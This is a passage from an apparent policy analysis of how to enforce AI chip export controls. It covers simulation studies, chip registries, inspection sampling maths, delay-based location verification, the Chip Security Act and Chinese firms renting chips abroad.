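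In one exchange, the model playing the US government first proposed lowering the performance limits to cover the A800 and H800, two chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The model playing American chipmakers offered data on Chinese substitutes and help with lobbying allies in return for legal protection for compliant chips and faster licences. The government model then dropped the unilateral tightening and committed to more finely graded limits.

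BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, dropping the test that had allowed exports of both chips, so the simulated government's first position was closer to what happened than the one it reached after negotiating. One exchange is weak evidence either way, and some of the models in the study had training data up to about 2024, which could have included the outcome.

The study's scores are better evidence. Le and colleagues graded predictions of whether a policy would help or harm each party on a scale from 0 to 1. A single model that saw all the parties scored 0.77. Separate models for each party scored 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of messages. Splitting the problem among simulated parties made the predictions worse, though it produced proposals and alliances that an analyst could inspect.

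Those alliances depended heavily on the models' instructions. Among thirteen simulated parties, none of 77 alliances crossed the US-China divide. When the models were told to reach across it, 37 of 72 alliances did. An analyst using such a simulation to predict cooperation on export enforcement could get either answer by changing the prompt.

The thirteen parties in the chip study don't include smugglers or brokers. Adding them would be difficult because Le and colleagues build each party from public records, and evaders keep their most important actions out of those records. The method is better suited to predicting how chipmakers and allied governments would respond to a proposed rule than to finding new diversion routes.

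### Which inputs did anyone measure?

| Model | Based on data | Assumed or guessed | Compared with real events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird | Number of distributors | Number of fronts, order sizes, losses | Later estimates for 2025 are far higher |
| Van der Zwet and colleagues | General findings about drug networks | Agents' rules, replacement of everyone removed | Broad patterns only |
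| Akhavantaheri and colleagues | Structure of the parts market | Number of firms, counterfeiters' capacity | Market behaviour, but not the effects of the two policies |
| Bin Ramli | UN trade data | The ban itself | No, the ban is hypothetical |
| Le and colleagues | Public records of each party | That models behave like institutions | Yes, for policies from 2024 onwards |

Only the language-model study graded its predictions systematically against recorded outcomes, and it didn't cover evasion. Le and colleagues cite a review of 35 earlier studies with similar simulated agents, 15 of which judged their results only by whether they looked plausible.

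Akhavantaheri and colleagues say they validated their model against published industry figures and a familiar pattern in supply chains, in which small changes in final demand cause larger swings in orders further up the chain. Experts also reviewed the agents' goals and dealings, though experts had supplied many of the inputs too. These checks suggest that the simulated market behaves like a market, but they don't show that a real buyback would increase counterfeits by the simulated amount.

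None of these models can reliably predict how many chips a new rule would stop. The 2023 forecast was the closest attempt, and its central figure was probably dozens of times too low.

### What the models have in common

Displacement appears in the route example, the counterfeit market and the aluminium simulation. In the route example it follows from the assumption that evaders take the best remaining route, so the agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it seems. The antimony figures show that large detours also happen in practice. An agency should therefore judge a new check by how many goods still reach barred buyers, since seizures at the check will fall even if evaders have only moved elsewhere.

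Checks are also more effective where evaders have few alternatives. In the route example, the team achieved most at the shared distributor. In the counterfeit model, exclusion worked once customers depended on independent sellers, and in the drug-style network, following leads worked best where people had fewer other contacts. For chips, this favours checking large distributors and server builders, and investigating insiders and brokers, over closing front companies one at a time.

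The speed of enforcement also matters, at least if replacements are as easy to find as van der Zwet and colleagues assume. ALX's founders set up their company within weeks of the new licence requirement, whereas Megaspeed was listed years after the American inquiry began.

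## Can records and inspections show where chips are?

Suppose an inspector visits the Kuala Lumpur data centre from the earlier example and counts 90 servers, but the export papers list 100. The other ten might be in China, or the company might have lawfully sold them to a neighbour or scrapped them after a fault. The inspector can't tell without an up-to-date record of what should be in the building.

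A *chip registry*, a database that identifies every controlled chip and tracks it from owner to owner until it is destroyed, would provide that record. BIS doesn't have one. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) recommended a pilot, and three years later Avellar and Grunewald still describe a registry as something BIS could set up.

### What would a registry record?

The proposals differ in detail, but together they cover four events in a chip's life.

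| Event | What the registry records | Who reports it | What an inspector learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Serial number and model | Chipmaker | Which chips exist |
| Sale | Buyer and delivery address | Each seller | Which site to visit |
| Transfer | New owner or new site | Current owner | Why a chip has moved |
| Disposal | Destruction or loss | Last owner | Why a chip is gone |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chipmakers report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry of such reports to the accounts that governments keep of nuclear material. It notes that fewer than two dozen plants could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation in 2023, so officials would have few plants to watch. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for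 AI* (2025) proposes that both producers and resellers report each transfer, with random audits added in a later phase.

If an owner sold a chip without reporting the sale, the registry would still list the chip under that owner's name, and the next inspector would ask that owner to produce it. This would also give honest resellers a reason to report their sales promptly.

Someone has to keep the records consistent. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a single body know where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

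BIS could begin collecting registry data through the licences it already issues. CNAS proposed making the data a condition of licences that BIS would normally approve. The licence rule of November 2026 now lets BIS impose that condition in five more countries. Chips delivered before the rule would still be missing from the registry. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that some foreign resellers and governments may not help record re-exports.

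Even without a full registry or serial numbers, an inspector can see when a building is far too small to hold what its owner bought. Electricity records could reveal the same kind of mismatch. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use.

### What does each check prove?

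Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of the main checks as low, medium or high. They give few cost figures, and the only detailed budget, which is for return requests, comes from the 2023 CNAS proposal.

**Export documents.** An auditor picks a random sample of exported chips and traces each one through its licence, invoice, shipping papers and the data centre's receiving log. If the records match, the parties' accounts are at least consistent. The check is cheap, and language models could do much of the reading, but it gets a low rating because an evader with moderate resources can forge papers or hide behind other companies.

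**Ownership checks.** For a high-risk order, the seller collects the names of the buyer's owners, directors and large shareholders and compares them with government blacklists. The seller can also search commercial databases for hidden links between companies, but will miss any that the data leave out. The seller pays for staff time and a subscription. This check can show who appears to own the buyer on the day of the sale, but not where the chips go afterwards. Its rating is medium.

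BIS could also check whether sellers find out who owns their customers. It could automatically compare sellers' ownership reports with export filings and flag any large customer without a report, which would help it identify sellers that avoid asking.

**Site visits.** Before a visit, the company submits its licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of its racks and the names of the staff who will be present. Inspectors then locate a random sample of chips, photograph them and report any discrepancies. A careful visit proves that those chips were in those racks that day. Site visits get a high rating, but they are the most intrusive check and take a lot of labour, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and cases where another check has found something odd.

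**Remote video** can come from fixed cameras or from a camera that an employee carries through the building. Each fixed camera has a built-in cryptographic credential that identifies it and is in view of another camera that would record any tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear material with sealed cameras, and UN inspectors once monitored missile-engine test stands in Iraq by remote control. When an employee carries the camera, the auditor gives unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

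Both versions save the inspector a trip, but a convincing fake feed could defeat them. Both get a medium rating. The IAEA's own fixed cameras are not for sale, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the commercial camera they suggest records its location and the time.

In a return request, BIS would draw serial numbers at random from the registry and give each chip's owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would examine the chip and send it back. If it arrived on time, it was probably in the right country and the owner still had access to it, though the check can't show who had been renting its computing power. The rating is high, although nobody has yet used the method for export controls.

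CNAS put the cost of checks at about $200 per chip, plus $10.8 million a year in fixed costs, mainly for 33 staff. Each check would therefore cost almost $22,000 at 500 checks a year, but about $2,400 at 5,000. At the planned capacity of 30,000 checks, the total would be about $16.8 million. CNAS's headline estimate for a programme of that capacity is $10 million to $12 million, so CNAS seems to have assumed that BIS would use only part of the capacity.

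| Check | What it can establish | Main cost | Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | The papers agree | Staff time, partly automated | Low |
| Ownership checks | Who appears to own the buyer before the sale | Staff time and databases | Medium |
| Site visits | The sampled chips are there that day | Travel and skilled inspectors | High |
| Remote video | The sampled chips appear to be there | Cameras and setup, or staff time for a walkthrough | Medium |
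| Return requests | A chosen chip is within a day or two's reach | Field offices, plus about $200 per chip | High |

### How far can the ratings be trusted?

Avellar and Grunewald say the ratings reflect their own judgment, not empirical testing. They imagined three kinds of opponent: a state-linked buyer with ample resources, a company that buys through intermediaries, and a broker that exists only to supply barred customers. A high rating means all three would find the check difficult to evade. A medium rating means a sophisticated opponent has a way around it, and a low rating means a moderately resourced opponent could defeat it alone.

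On that scale, the high rating for site visits must apply only to well-run visits, since Avellar and Grunewald themselves cite the Super Micro indictment as a warning that a host can stage a visit.

CSET ranks the options differently. It compared them on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found that signals from the chip, backed by physical inspections, were more robust than video or mail-in checks. Both studies support site visits, but they disagree on return requests. Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS paper that proposed a return programme in 2023, so the 2026 endorsement of that idea is not independent.

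A trial would be better evidence than either ranking. CNAS estimated in 2023 that a pilot registry, using some of BIS's existing inspections, could cost less than $1 million. BIS could hide a known number of decoys in a cooperating data centre and see how many its inspectors find.

### How many chips must inspectors check?

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. Let *d* be the share of chips that are missing from the place where the registry puts them. A chip picked at random is in place with probability 1 − d. If the inspector picks *n* chips independently, the chance that all of them are in place is (1 − d)ⁿ, because the probabilities multiply. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

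**1 − (1 − d)ⁿ**

To make that chance at least 95%, (1 − d)ⁿ must be no larger than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − d)

If 1% of the chips are missing, the inspector needs 299 checks (−2.996 ÷ −0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up). If 10% are missing, 29 checks are enough (−2.996 ÷ −0.1054 = 28.4, rounded up).

| Share missing | Checks for 90% confidence | Checks for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
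| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 |

The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula, so 299 checks work as well for ten million chips as for 100,000. At a small site, an inspector who never checks the same unit twice needs slightly fewer checks. If ten of the 100 servers in Kuala Lumpur were missing, 25 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

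The total number of exported chips does matter if the aim is to detect a fixed number of missing ones. CNAS wanted 90% confidence of noticing if 10,000 chips, roughly enough for a large training cluster, had disappeared within any six months. If a million chips have been exported, 10,000 is 1% of them, and reaching that confidence takes about 460 checks a year. The number of checks rises tenfold if ten million have been exported, because the missing chips are then 0.1% of the total.

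The formula also requires the inspector to choose from the whole stock. Suppose that 1% of the world's exported chips are missing and that all the missing chips belong to one of 100 equally large data centres. An inspector who visits one centre at random and checks 299 chips there has only a 1% chance of having chosen the centre with missing chips. Return requests make it easier to sample the whole stock, because BIS can send 299 of them to owners all over the world without sending inspectors abroad.

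An incomplete registry would cause false alarms. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. If an honest operator reported none of a year's replacements at that rate, a random sample of 299 registered chips would have a 74% chance of including at least one that was no longer there. Unless owners record disposals, inspectors would spend much of their time investigating chips that had been removed because they were faulty.

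The same study offers some evidence that return requests would be practical. Data-centre staff would already swap out about nine of every 2,000 chips a year, and CNAS's programme would add one more.

### What if the units on show are not genuine?

The formula assumes that an inspector who looks for a missing chip will notice that it is missing. A convincing copy in its place breaks that assumption. If *q* is the chance that the inspector recognises a copy, and the host has replaced every missing chip with one, the formula becomes

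1 − (1 − d × q)ⁿ

If 10% of the chips are missing and copies have replaced them, inspectors need 29 checks to be 95% confident of catching at least one copy, provided they recognise every copy they examine. If they recognise half of the copies, they need 59 checks, and if they recognise one in ten, they need 299. If the copies always pass, no number of checks will help. An inspector who relies on stickers could examine every server in a warehouse and still report that none was missing.

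To make checks harder to fool, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to examine labels for signs of tampering. For greater certainty, they would screen chips by serial number, then switch them on and verify their identity cryptographically. This takes longer, but inspectors may not need many tests. If half of the servers in a warehouse were non-working copies, switching on five at random would give a 97% chance of finding at least one copy.

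Inspectors should also compare the credentials of everyone present with the names the company submitted beforehand. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should choose which servers to check, because a host who picks the sample can keep a few real machines to show visitors.

Inspecting at short notice gives the host less time to prepare. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department choose among several ways of securing exported chips, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not require random or short-notice visits. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection fits what the inspection games show about schedules that an evader can predict. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told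 Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company attestations among the options. Without an independent check, an attestation would be little better than the signed customer statements that sellers already collect.

The bill is not yet law. In early December 2026, it cleared the last committee objection to its inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

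Even perfect inspections of registered chips would miss chips that nobody registered. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where its early inspections of declared facilities failed to reveal a secret weapons programme. It then began to assess everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. BIS would likewise have to combine its inspections with payment records, tips and trade data.

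### Certified distributors and approved shippers

A blacklist stops a company only after someone has recognised it as a risk. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (Harithas, 2024), a CSIS report, instead proposes a list of companies allowed to handle controlled chips. Distributors, resellers and shippers would all have to qualify before handling them.

Sellers would attend a workshop on export rules and warning signs, pass a test and take a refresher at least once a year. BIS could revoke a seller's certificate if an audit found that it had neglected its customer checks. Shippers would have to meet a longer list of requirements, including a five-year compliance record, staff background checks, package screening and sound finances.

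A buyer would have to name an approved shipper at the time of purchase, or the sale would be cancelled. Each shipment would travel with a *digital waybill*, an electronic transport document with a unique code that customs officers could sign at each stop. Every month, shippers would report to BIS any consignment that had not arrived within two to four weeks, and BIS could then make a spot check. To reward cooperation, Harithas would give sellers a share of the waybill fees and give faster customs clearance to shippers that submit to audits.

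The scheme would have made some of the alleged routes harder to use. ALX sent its goods to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, and the scheme would have required an approved carrier to vouch for the journey. Small dealers could also no longer claim that they didn't know the rules. But an evader can pass an exam as easily as an honest dealer, so the certificate is useful mainly because BIS can revoke it.

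The proposal's biggest gap is diversion after delivery. Company-1 allegedly received its servers before they went on to China, so the shipper would have had no missing shipment to report. Harithas focused on the start of the journey because he considers diverted goods almost impossible to follow once they have passed through several countries, and he accepts that some evaders would still get through. In a later essay, CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy*, he keeps the proposal but argues that enforcement should prioritize chipmaking tools, because chip controls are so leaky that they can at best raise China's costs in the short run.

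Certification and a registry would work better together, because certification controls who may sell and carry chips, and a registry gives inspectors a reason to come back a year later.

### Secrets, sovereignty and cost

Data-centre operators have reason to resist inspections, because a rack map and an inventory would show a competitor or an intelligence service how much computing power a company has. Harithas rejected a full registry partly on privacy grounds. He notes that Intel put a serial number in each Pentium III processor in 1999 but dropped the numbers from later chips after a public backlash.

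Those processors were in home computers, where an identifying number could help track a person. Controlled AI chips are mostly in commercial data centres and already have unique identifiers. The registry could also stay confidential, as American export filings do now. Commercial secrecy is a better argument against site visits than against return requests, which let BIS see one chip but not the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with more physical access can use less advanced verification technology. A company that refuses site visits may therefore have to accept more monitoring equipment.

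Governments may object to foreign officials inspecting companies on their territory, or to a rule that makes those companies send their property to an American embassy on two days' notice. The United States can make cooperation a condition of buying the chips, but a host government can still refuse entry to American inspectors. Host governments would accept local inspectors more readily. CNAS suggested that nine countries, including Singapore, Malaysia and India, run their own checks with American training. Harithas, a former Singaporean official, proposes regional teams of two to four American specialists and customs officers from partner countries. He warns that the partner countries' customs agencies put trade and port revenue first, so they would need something in return.

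The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That may be true of a worldwide registry, but BIS has inspected exported goods for years. CNAS's return programme would cost about $11 million a year for 500 checks, which is less than 5% of BIS's 2026 budget and about the cost of 310 H100s at the price in the Earthmade case.

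Staff would be harder to find than money. The programme needs someone in each of 30 field offices, while BIS has only about a dozen agents overseas. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One officer in each place and three people at headquarters would cost about $1.8 million a year in salaries at CNAS's rates.

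## Can a chip prove its own location?

A return request can show that a chip is in the right country, but someone has to take the chip out of its server and send it to an embassy. *Location verification*, which uses technical evidence from a chip or its network to show where the chip is, could confirm the country while the chip keeps working.

The main method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective and not invasive. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop, and that the servers that send the messages would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure would buy about 44 H100 servers at the price in the Earthmade case.

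### What the delay proves

Each check involves a chip and a *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known place.

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and confirms that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance that a signal could have covered, there and back, in the time.

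The number is new each time, so nobody can record an old reply and use it again.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 km a second. For a round trip of *t* seconds,

maximum distance = 200,000 × t ÷ 2

Signals travel through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Each further millisecond adds 100 km. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Radio signals travel at up to 300,000 km a second, so a cautious regulator would allow 1,500 km for the same 10 milliseconds.

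Suppose the Kuala Lumpur data centre from the earlier example replies to a landmark in Singapore, about 300 km away, in 8 milliseconds. Its chips are then within 800 km of Singapore, or 1,200 km on the cautious assumption. The nearest sizeable Chinese city, Sanya, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chips are not in China, though they might still be in Sumatra or southern Thailand. Replies to several landmarks would narrow the area, since the chips must be within range of all of them. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so even a landmark there would have to receive a reply within about a millisecond to rule out a site in China.

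A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. Congestion, an indirect cable route or a busy computer can add tens of milliseconds, so a chip in the next room may respond as slowly as one 3,000 km away. A chip that doesn't respond at all may be broken, switched off or on a network with no internet connection. In either case, the regulator knows only that the check did not confirm the chip's location, and has to ask the owner for an explanation or send an inspector.

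The method is therefore better at clearing honest owners than at finding smuggled chips, whose owners can keep them offline. A chip's failure to respond is stronger evidence of smuggling when more of the legitimate chips respond. Suppose a country has received 100,000 chips and 1% of them are now in China. If every owner must take part, and faults stop 0.5% of the legitimate chips from responding, about 1,500 chips don't respond and two-thirds of those are in China. If taking part is voluntary and the owners of a fifth of the legitimate chips decline, about 21,200 chips don't respond and fewer than 5% of those are in China.

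### Keys, boxes and trackers

The delay shows where the key is rather than the chip itself, so if someone copied the key out of a chip, another machine near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. Chipmakers therefore have to keep the key in protected hardware that signs messages without releasing the key. The landmark needs protection too, because an intruder who controlled it could report any delay.

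Avellar and Grunewald also warn that evaders could manipulate the network between the chip and the server. They suggest adding landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion and creating a registry that ties each chip to a site. Without the registry, the server would have no record of which chips should respond.

A boxed chip has no power or network connection, so the method can't locate it between the factory and the data centre. In the Super Micro case, a logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers during that period. A later check could still have exposed any missing servers, because a non-working copy can't sign a challenge, however convincing its labels. But Company-1 might have replied that its servers were waiting to be installed, so a rule would need to set a deadline for each chip's first response.

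*Shipment trackers* can show a chip's location for part of its journey. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips. People in the server trade described trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, usually in the packaging and in one 2024 case inside the servers as well. A tracker doesn't need the buyer's cooperation, but one in the packaging stops being useful once somebody unpacks the server. The authorities reportedly use trackers only on shipments they are already investigating, so the devices help build cases but reveal little about other shipments.

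### Nvidia's software

In December 2025 Nvidia described a program that lets data-centre operators monitor the health, power use and location of their chips. The program was optional, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Nvidia released it free to all its data-centre customers in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence (Converge Digest, 2026). Customers install the program on their servers, which then send measurements to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia estimates location partly from network delays.

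TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software works with Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the two newer generations. Most of the American court cases involve Hopper chips or the older A100. Hopper chips could probably support a signed check, since Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype worked on the H100.

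A more basic weakness is that the program runs on the owner's computers. As *5G CATS* points out, the owner can disable or remove it.

In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring new cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in the software if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the software at all *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States.

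TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that evaders had diverted about 466,000 chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia hasn't disclosed a timetable, the penalties for refusing, or how it will determine chips' locations during an audit.

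The requirement should work best on companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, since a front company that plans to disappear after one order has little reason to comply. Nvidia both sells the chips and runs the service, so BIS would be relying on Nvidia's evidence about its own customers. Giving BIS or an independent auditor control of the landmarks would remove that conflict of interest.

### A proposal to use 5G networks

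Honest replies vary in how long they take, so the server has to set a time limit that nearly all of them meet. An evader can hide extra distance in the gap between that limit and the fastest honest reply, about 100 km for every millisecond. On the ordinary internet the gap is wide, because each reply passes through the owner's computer and a series of routers.

*5G CATS*, a November 2026 proposal from engineers at Texas A&M University, would narrow the gap by giving each AI chip its own mobile radio. The radio, the signing hardware and a switch that can halt computing would share a sealed package with the chip, out of reach of the owner's software. Each approved data centre would have a private 5G cell run by a licensed phone company. The regulator's server would send challenges through the cell at random times. It would also check the phone company's records to confirm that the chip was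 connected to that cell and not an imitation.

The engineers simulated 20,000 checks on each of two kinds of network, an ordinary 5G cell and one they configured for short, steady delays. They set each limit to accept 99.9% of honest replies.

| | Ordinary 5G | Low-delay 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Median round trip | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Limit for accepting a reply | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Gap between the limit and the fastest honest reply | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
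| Extra distance the gap could hide | 3,928 km | 260 km |

They then simulated a chip in a barred region whose owner forwards its replies over fibre to an approved site. The low-delay system rejected every reply once the fibre was 300 km long. Ordinary 5G rejected every reply only once the fibre reached 2,000 km, because a reply has to wait its turn to transmit and that wait can absorb the extra delay. This distance is still well below the 3,928 km in the table, which is a pessimistic estimate based on the two fastest replies out of 20,000.

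The simulation also shows that false alarms can disable honest chips. An earlier design called PowerCATS, which measures delays over power lines, permanently erases a chip's key when a check fails. A limit that accepts 99.9% of honest replies rejects one in a thousand, so honest chips eventually fail a check. When the engineers applied the erasure rule to 20 honest chips over 1,000 low-delay checks each, it permanently disabled 11.

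The engineers' alternative is a short lease, in which each successful check lets the chip compute for a limited time and a failure pauses it only until the next success. The server flags a chip as suspicious after nine or more failures in its last 1,000 checks. If failures are independent, an honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged. The rule flagged none of the 20 honest chips, though the engineers acknowledge that 20 chips are too few to confirm a probability that small.

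Nobody has tested the system on hardware. The simulation had one chip in each cell and no other traffic, whereas a large data centre has thousands of chips. It also left out the comparison with the phone company's records. Its radio conditions were ideal, but it lacked two features that should make replies faster, so the engineers don't claim that a real network would do better or worse. Even if the system worked as designed, it would cover only future chips, because the radio has to go inside the package.

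### The Chip Security Act

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Under the text that Rehman quotes, the mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. Commerce could choose delay checks, among other mechanisms.

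The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer, says the bill would require chipmakers to track their processors' locations. The committee's text is looser. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), it does not require location tracking or remote shut-off, it allows a company's existing security practices to count as a security mechanism, and it lets Commerce waive some requirements that would harm American competitiveness. Commerce could therefore satisfy the law with either a strong system or a weak one.

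The bill would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion and Commerce to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The reporting duty may matter as much as the technology, because it would apply whichever mechanism Commerce chose.

The committee voted 42 to 0. The text had changed very little by 3 December 2026, when Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, cleared the bill for the annual defence package, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. Both chambers must still approve the final package before it goes to the president, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. If that happened in December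 2026, Commerce's deadline would fall in December 2027.

The industry's argument that tracking might be infeasible is now much weaker. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America's summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia made its own software compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia evidently considers tracking workable as a commercial service, though it has published no test against a determined evader.

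### Hidden access and other objections

Chinese officials and some security specialists worry that a location feature could hide a *back door*, a secret way to reach or control a chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Parameter, a finance site, later reported that Beijing had cautioned Nvidia against adding security vulnerabilities to its products. These warnings could be valid even though they also serve a commercial purpose, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

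Nvidia made a similar argument in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that back doors and remote off-switches would help hackers and hostile governments. He gave the example of the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993, planning to hold a copy of every key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could block the government's access and still use the encryption. Reber distinguished such built-in access from optional software that the user controls. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds blurs that distinction, because a neocloud that wants to keep buying can no longer refuse the software.

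Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence only reads data. "There is no kill switch," it told CNBC, whose report Vietnam Star republished. Outsiders can check part of this claim because the program on the customer's servers is open source, but they cannot learn from that code what the chip's internal software or Nvidia's cloud service does. An independent laboratory could examine both, but no examination can prove that a complex chip has no hidden functions.

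The security risk depends mostly on whether the system can only locate a chip or can also stop it. A delay check requires a chip to sign a number and gives the server no control over the chip. The 5G proposal includes an off-switch, and anyone who took over the regulator's server could use it to halt every chip the server supervises. Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would add a similar control by requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip, which a system would verify before the chip could connect. The case for the Chip Security Act doesn't depend on the power to stop chips.

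Privacy is easier to protect, because BIS could require only a delay check, which would reveal just which chip answered, that it was running and roughly how far away it could be. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects data on how heavily a customer uses its chips, which the customer may not want a supplier to have. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

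The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, fears that the bill would reduce their export sales. Three security companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that better verification would instead speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which relays an NBC report. The three companies develop location technology and acknowledged that they would profit from the bill. Neither side supports its claim with sales figures. The security companies' prediction depends on BIS granting licences faster to buyers whose chips respond to location checks.

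False alarms would also be a daily problem at scale. If 100,000 correctly located chips each answered one check a day and one reply in a thousand came too late, about 100 chips would fail the check every day. Requiring repeated failures before responding would remove most of these false alarms, but a power cut or broken cable could still stop thousands of chips at one site from replying. A mistaken phone call to the operator would do little harm, but a mistaken automatic shutdown could take a hospital's computing offline.

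## What do buyers do when smuggling becomes harder?

Smuggled chips have become very expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* relays a report that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, which costs about $600,000 elsewhere, sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026. That is more than four times the normal price, a far wider gap than in the Earthmade and Shenzhen deals. Better enforcement raises prices, but so does strong demand. At that price, Chinese AI developers have good reason to look for alternatives to smuggled chips. They can rent chips abroad, buy weaker chips that Washington allows, use Chinese ones, or find ways to train their models with less computing.

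### Renting chips abroad

Chinese technology groups have been the biggest clients of data centres in Southeast Asia. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle to lease 100,000 chips there, and ByteDance and Alibaba are seeking similar long leases, according to Tom's Hardware. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, has discussed renting at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe. ChinaTalk estimates rented capacity at about a million H100 equivalents, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips.

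Until recently, most of the industry considered these rentals lawful. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips in August 2026, in a review that followed the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Since 19 November, large rentals have required a licence, which BIS considers case by case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 223 B300s are enough to exceed the threshold. Moonshot's 8,000 Blackwells would exceed it at least 24 times over. The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

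Suppliers have reportedly gone further than the rule requires. Before the rule appeared, Nvidia had told its cloud partners verbally that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers, though it has not confirmed this publicly. Since the rule appeared, sellers have refused to supply cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese clients, Leon writes in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, a summary of reports by CNBC and the Financial Times. Leon adds that B300 rents fell by about 7% in a month as Asian cloud companies looked for American tenants. Rents would fall if Chinese customers were being shut out, but one month of prices is weak evidence of that. Chinese tenants may face higher costs even as rents fall for others. One of CNBC's sources said that Moonshot had been asked for 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese client.

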